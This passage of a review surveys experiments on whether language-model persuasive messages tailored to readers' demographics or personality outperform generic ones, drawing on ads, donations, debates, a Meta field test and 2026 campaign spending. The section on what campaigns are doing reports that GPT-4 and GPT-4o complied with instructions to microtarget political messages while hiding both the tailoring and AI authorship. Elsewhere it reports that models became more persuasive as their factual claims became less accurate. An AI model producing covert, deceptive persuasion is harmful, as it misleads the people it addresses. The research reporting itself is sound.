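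In a hypothetical example, supporters of a carbon tax rate two ads for it highly and opponents rate both poorly, so ratings and attitudes are strongly correlated among the readers of either ad. Everyone rates ad A half a point above ad B because it is better written, but neither ad changes anyone's mind. Despite the strong correlation, a campaign would gain nothing by switching from B to A. Matching is also a switch from one version of an ad to another for the same reader.

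Something similar happened in a trial with 569 people aged 18 to 24 in Vermont, *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs*. About half of them saw eight messages against vaping and the rest saw eight about sun safety. The vaping messages got favourable responses, but had no effect on beliefs about vaping, perceptions of its harms or behaviour in the full sample. Yet among those who saw them, people who rated the messages as more effective were less likely a month later to intend to try cigarettes. Anyone looking only at that correlation would have concluded that the messages worked. (It came from an exploratory analysis, and the trial did not compare one vaping message with another.)

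Carrella and colleagues reply by citing a longitudinal vaping experiment by Ma and colleagues, which is the right kind of evidence because it concerns differences between messages. Ma and colleagues randomly assigned people to messages, and their perceptions of those messages statistically accounted for the whole effect on later susceptibility to vaping. Carrella and colleagues add that their own scale also covers attitudes and intentions, and that such measures have reliably indicated which messages work.

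In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of studies up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues treat perceived persuasiveness as a proxy for actual changes of opinion, since readers can find a message very persuasive in principle and keep their own opinion. They also describe an experiment in which people thought an adviser less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to follow its advice.

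Ratings are probably good enough to rule out messages that people find clearly unconvincing. They are much less certain to show whether matching helps, because the two versions of a ChatGPT ad differ by only a few hundredths of a point. Even a good proxy could miss a difference that small or show one by chance. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues avoided this problem by running personalised language-model ads as real campaigns on Meta's platforms.

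## Studies that measured attitudes, donations and engagement

Researchers can also avoid the weakness of ratings without buying ads, by asking people their position on an issue after they read a message and comparing their answers with those of people who read nothing. Hackenburg and Margetts did this in the first large test of language-model microtargeting to include both a control group and a generic message.

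### Matched, generic and mismatched messages from GPT-4

The 8,587 participants, all in the United States, first reported their age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four political positions. For a matched message, it received between one and nine of the reader's real attributes, which covered demographics and politics but not personality. For a mismatched message it received wrong attributes, and for a generic message it received none. A tenth of the participants read no message and served as the control group.

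The table gives the attitude change for each kind of message, in percentage points compared with the control group:

| Issue | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Among the averages, only the difference between generic and mismatched messages was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The matched messages fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either (p = 0.226 against generic, 0.152 against mismatched). They did significantly worse than the generic messages on China and NATO, and significantly better on no issue. Extra information didn't help much either, as each additional attribute added 0.13 points, which could easily be chance.

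A small benefit from matching is still possible. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from matched messages doing about 3.6 points worse than generic ones to doing 0.9 points better.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had both worked on the ChatGPT studies of iPhone and trainer ads, objected in a letter to the journal. They argued that GPT-4 had barely personalised the messages, and that a null result was to be expected when matching on "simple sociodemographics" rather than "rich psychological characteristics". In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. Their data support it, since readers of matched messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to say the message would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves.

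They call the second point puzzling because party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes, and campaigns have this information but usually can't find out voters' psychological traits. They add that several of the studies their critics cite, including the one by Simchon and colleagues, did not measure attitude change.

The reply is convincing about what campaigns can do today, but an experiment on party and age can't show that matching to openness would fail.

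### The penalty for a mismatch

Among the NATO messages, the generic one beat both the matched and the mismatched ones, and a campaign that matched its messages would have lost 2.75 points compared with using the generic one. Matched messages beat mismatched ones by 4.66 points, a highly significant difference, so anyone comparing only those two would have wrongly concluded that matching works very well.

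The gap between matched and mismatched messages is the sum of two parts:

matched − mismatched = (matched − generic) + (generic − mismatched)

A campaign gains only the first part, because the second is a penalty for sending people the wrong message, which the campaign can avoid by not tailoring its messages.

The German participants in Behl and Zarbock's experiment also agreed most after generic arguments and least after mismatched ones, but this order did not hold on every topic. Matched arguments did slightly better than generic ones on banning extremist parties and on lifting Germany's limit on public debt, and worse on nuclear power and a motorway speed limit. None of these differences was significant. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much any of the arguments persuaded people.

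The evidence on donations is more mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each person saw six short social media posts for six cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had one post matched to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, one generic post and one mismatched post. The mismatched post was written for a very different reader. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, would see an appeal aimed at young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

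In the first experiment, matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second, matched posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The advantage over generic posts was significant (p = 0.010). Unlike in the first experiment, mismatched posts raised almost as much as generic ones.

Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment but recruited new human writers, who wrote the matched posts for people like themselves. The researchers think this explains the gain. If so, the gain is mainly evidence about human writers who know their audience, though the researchers found no significant difference between human and GPT-4.5 posts in how much matching helped.

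Matching made no significant difference to how persuasive people rated the human posts, but GPT-4.5's posts scored lower when they were mismatched to the reader (4.55 out of 7) than when they were matched (4.93) or generic (4.94).

This table splits the gap into its two parts for each study:

| Study and measure | Matched − mismatched | Matched − generic | Generic − mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
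| Hackenburg and Margetts: attitude, percentage points | 1.71 | −1.37 | 3.08 |
| Behl and Zarbock: agreement, 1 to 9 | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment: rating of GPT-4.5 posts, 1 to 7 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.39 |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment: donations for all posts, % of bonus | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

In the first three rows, the mismatched messages account for the entire gap. The third row is the most relevant to the 2024 study because it also uses ratings of short texts written by a language model. The 2024 study had no generic rewrites, so its ChatGPT result could also come entirely from a mismatch penalty. But matching itself may also have helped, since personality may work differently from demographics, and the personalised Rome ad in the study by Matz and colleagues beat a generic one.

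The penalty also makes wrong inferences about readers' traits more harmful, so Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when they doubt their data.

### Tailoring in conversation

Personal data might be more useful in a conversation than in an ad, because a chatbot, unlike an ad, can adapt to what a person has just told it. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question for about ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

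GPT-4 with this information was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent without it, raising the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent by 81%. Without the information, GPT-4 raised those odds by 22%, which was not significant. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of personalisation, and that difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), with 150 debates for each version. Human opponents did no better with the information than without it.

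The debates were also an odd setting for persuasion, because participants had to defend a side that the researchers had picked for them. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, they tended to become more convinced of that side. Salvi and colleagues found little difference in style between GPT-4's personalised and non-personalised arguments, so it isn't clear how the model used the participants' data.

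A much larger study found a far smaller benefit from personalisation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tested three ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their explanation of it. The other two trained the model, or a second model that picked its replies, on such opinions plus demographic and political data.

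On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), when conversations without it moved people by about 8.5 points. No single method added more than one point. Other factors mostly mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
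| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o, against a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, against the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Another prompt told the model to use moral reframing, which means putting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values. This resembles matching, but it worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

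The *Science* estimate deserves more weight than the one from the debates, which came from a small experiment and only narrowly reached statistical significance. Significant results from small experiments are likely to be overestimates. The *Science* estimate can also explain why the earlier experiment with GPT-4 messages detected no benefit from tailoring. If the true benefit is about 0.4 points, an experiment of that design would need roughly 50 times as many people to detect it reliably. Tailoring to demographics and opinions therefore probably helps a little, at least in conversation, but neither study of conversations tested tailoring to personality.

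### A field test on Meta's platforms

All of these people knew they were taking part in research. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms and measured how users engaged with them. They report the results in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 write ads for *Guardian* articles on travel, culture and cities, aimed at women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people aged 55 and over. The models personalised the ads in three ways:

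- Linguistic ads changed the tone and the way they addressed the reader.
- Conceptual ads added themes that were not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- Contextual ads picked out the parts of the article most likely to interest the group.

GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers ran the best ads for a single travel article. Each group saw five versions, including a generic ad and a picture with no text. Every version had a budget of €20 a day for three days and reached between about 480 and 820 people. These are the percentages who liked, shared, saved or otherwise interacted with the ad:

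| Group | No text | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

None of the three kinds of personalisation had a significant overall effect. Linguistic personalisation reduced engagement among older people (p = 0.005), which was the clearest result. The picture without text did as well as most of the ads, which suggests that the wording didn't matter much.

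But the test was too small to rule out a useful gain. With about 600 people per version, it could reliably detect only differences of around seven percentage points or more within a group. Pooled across all four groups, the published figures are about 22.0% for the personalised ads and 20.6% for the generic ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it would be useful to an advertiser if it were real. Personalised ads also tended to cost less per interaction. Among young people, the linguistic ad cost €0.10 and the generic ad €0.13.

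Meta's ad delivery also makes these figures hard to read as evidence of persuasion. The researchers used Meta's A/B testing tool, which splits the audience into separate groups, but within each group Meta's algorithm still picks the users it predicts will engage, so the test is not a true randomised experiment. One ad may do better than another because of its wording or because Meta showed it to a more receptive audience, and El Fraihi and colleagues do not treat their results as estimates of persuasion. The ads were not political, and the study did not test personality.

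The researchers also showed the four versions with text to 800 people from the same groups and asked which they preferred. Men, women and young people all picked the generic ad most often (42%, 42% and 37%), yet it got no more engagement than the others on Meta. Older people preferred the conceptual ad for themselves but thought their peers would like the linguistic one, the version older users engaged with less. These results are direct evidence against relying on stated preferences, although the survey and the platform measured different things under different conditions.

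### Wording that changes who sees an ad

El Fraihi and colleagues ran the personalised ads again without targeting, so that Meta's algorithm could show them to any adult in the UK. They compared the ads' audiences with the audience for a picture without text, which was 62.7% men.

The linguistic ad for women lowered the share of men by about eight percentage points, to 54.4%, while the one for men raised it slightly, to 64.2%. The contextual ad for young people raised their share from 41% to 49%. Tailoring backfired for people over 55, whose share of the audience Meta reached fell from 14% to about 8% with the linguistic and conceptual ads written for them.

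Part of these shifts could come from adding any text at all, because the researchers did not run a generic ad in this test. But the linguistic ads for men and for women both had text, and their audiences still differed by almost ten points.

The algorithm uses an ad's content to predict who will engage with it, and chooses the audience on that basis. A campaign might therefore not need to know anyone's openness to experience. It could write one ad for open people and another for less open people, and let the platform find a receptive audience for each. This is speculation, since the study covered only age and gender, and the results for older people show that the platform may do the opposite of what the advertiser wants.

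### What campaigns are doing

The models in these experiments did not refuse to help with political targeting. Simchon and colleagues had asked only for a rephrasing, but Hackenburg and Margetts explicitly told GPT-4 that it was an expert in microtargeting, and that readers should not notice the tailoring or learn that an AI had written the message. GPT-4 wrote thousands of messages under these instructions. Behl and Zarbock later gave GPT-4o a similar role, and it also complied.

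American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That puts the 2024 total at about $60,000 at most, so the multiple is large mainly because such ads were rare then. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

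Most of the reporting is about uses of AI other than tailoring ads. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that candidates used AI to improve their own image and make their opponents look bad. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas, was among the candidates who appeared in the most deepfakes.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported after the election that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost heavily, but this doesn't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters, because Republicans might have lost by more without them.

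This coverage describes narrow targeting mainly as a plan for later elections. In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid reports that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them serve ads to "hyper-specific audiences". Campaigns may already be further along in using AI to converse with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study that compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, cites reports that campaigns now use AI to exchange text messages with voters.
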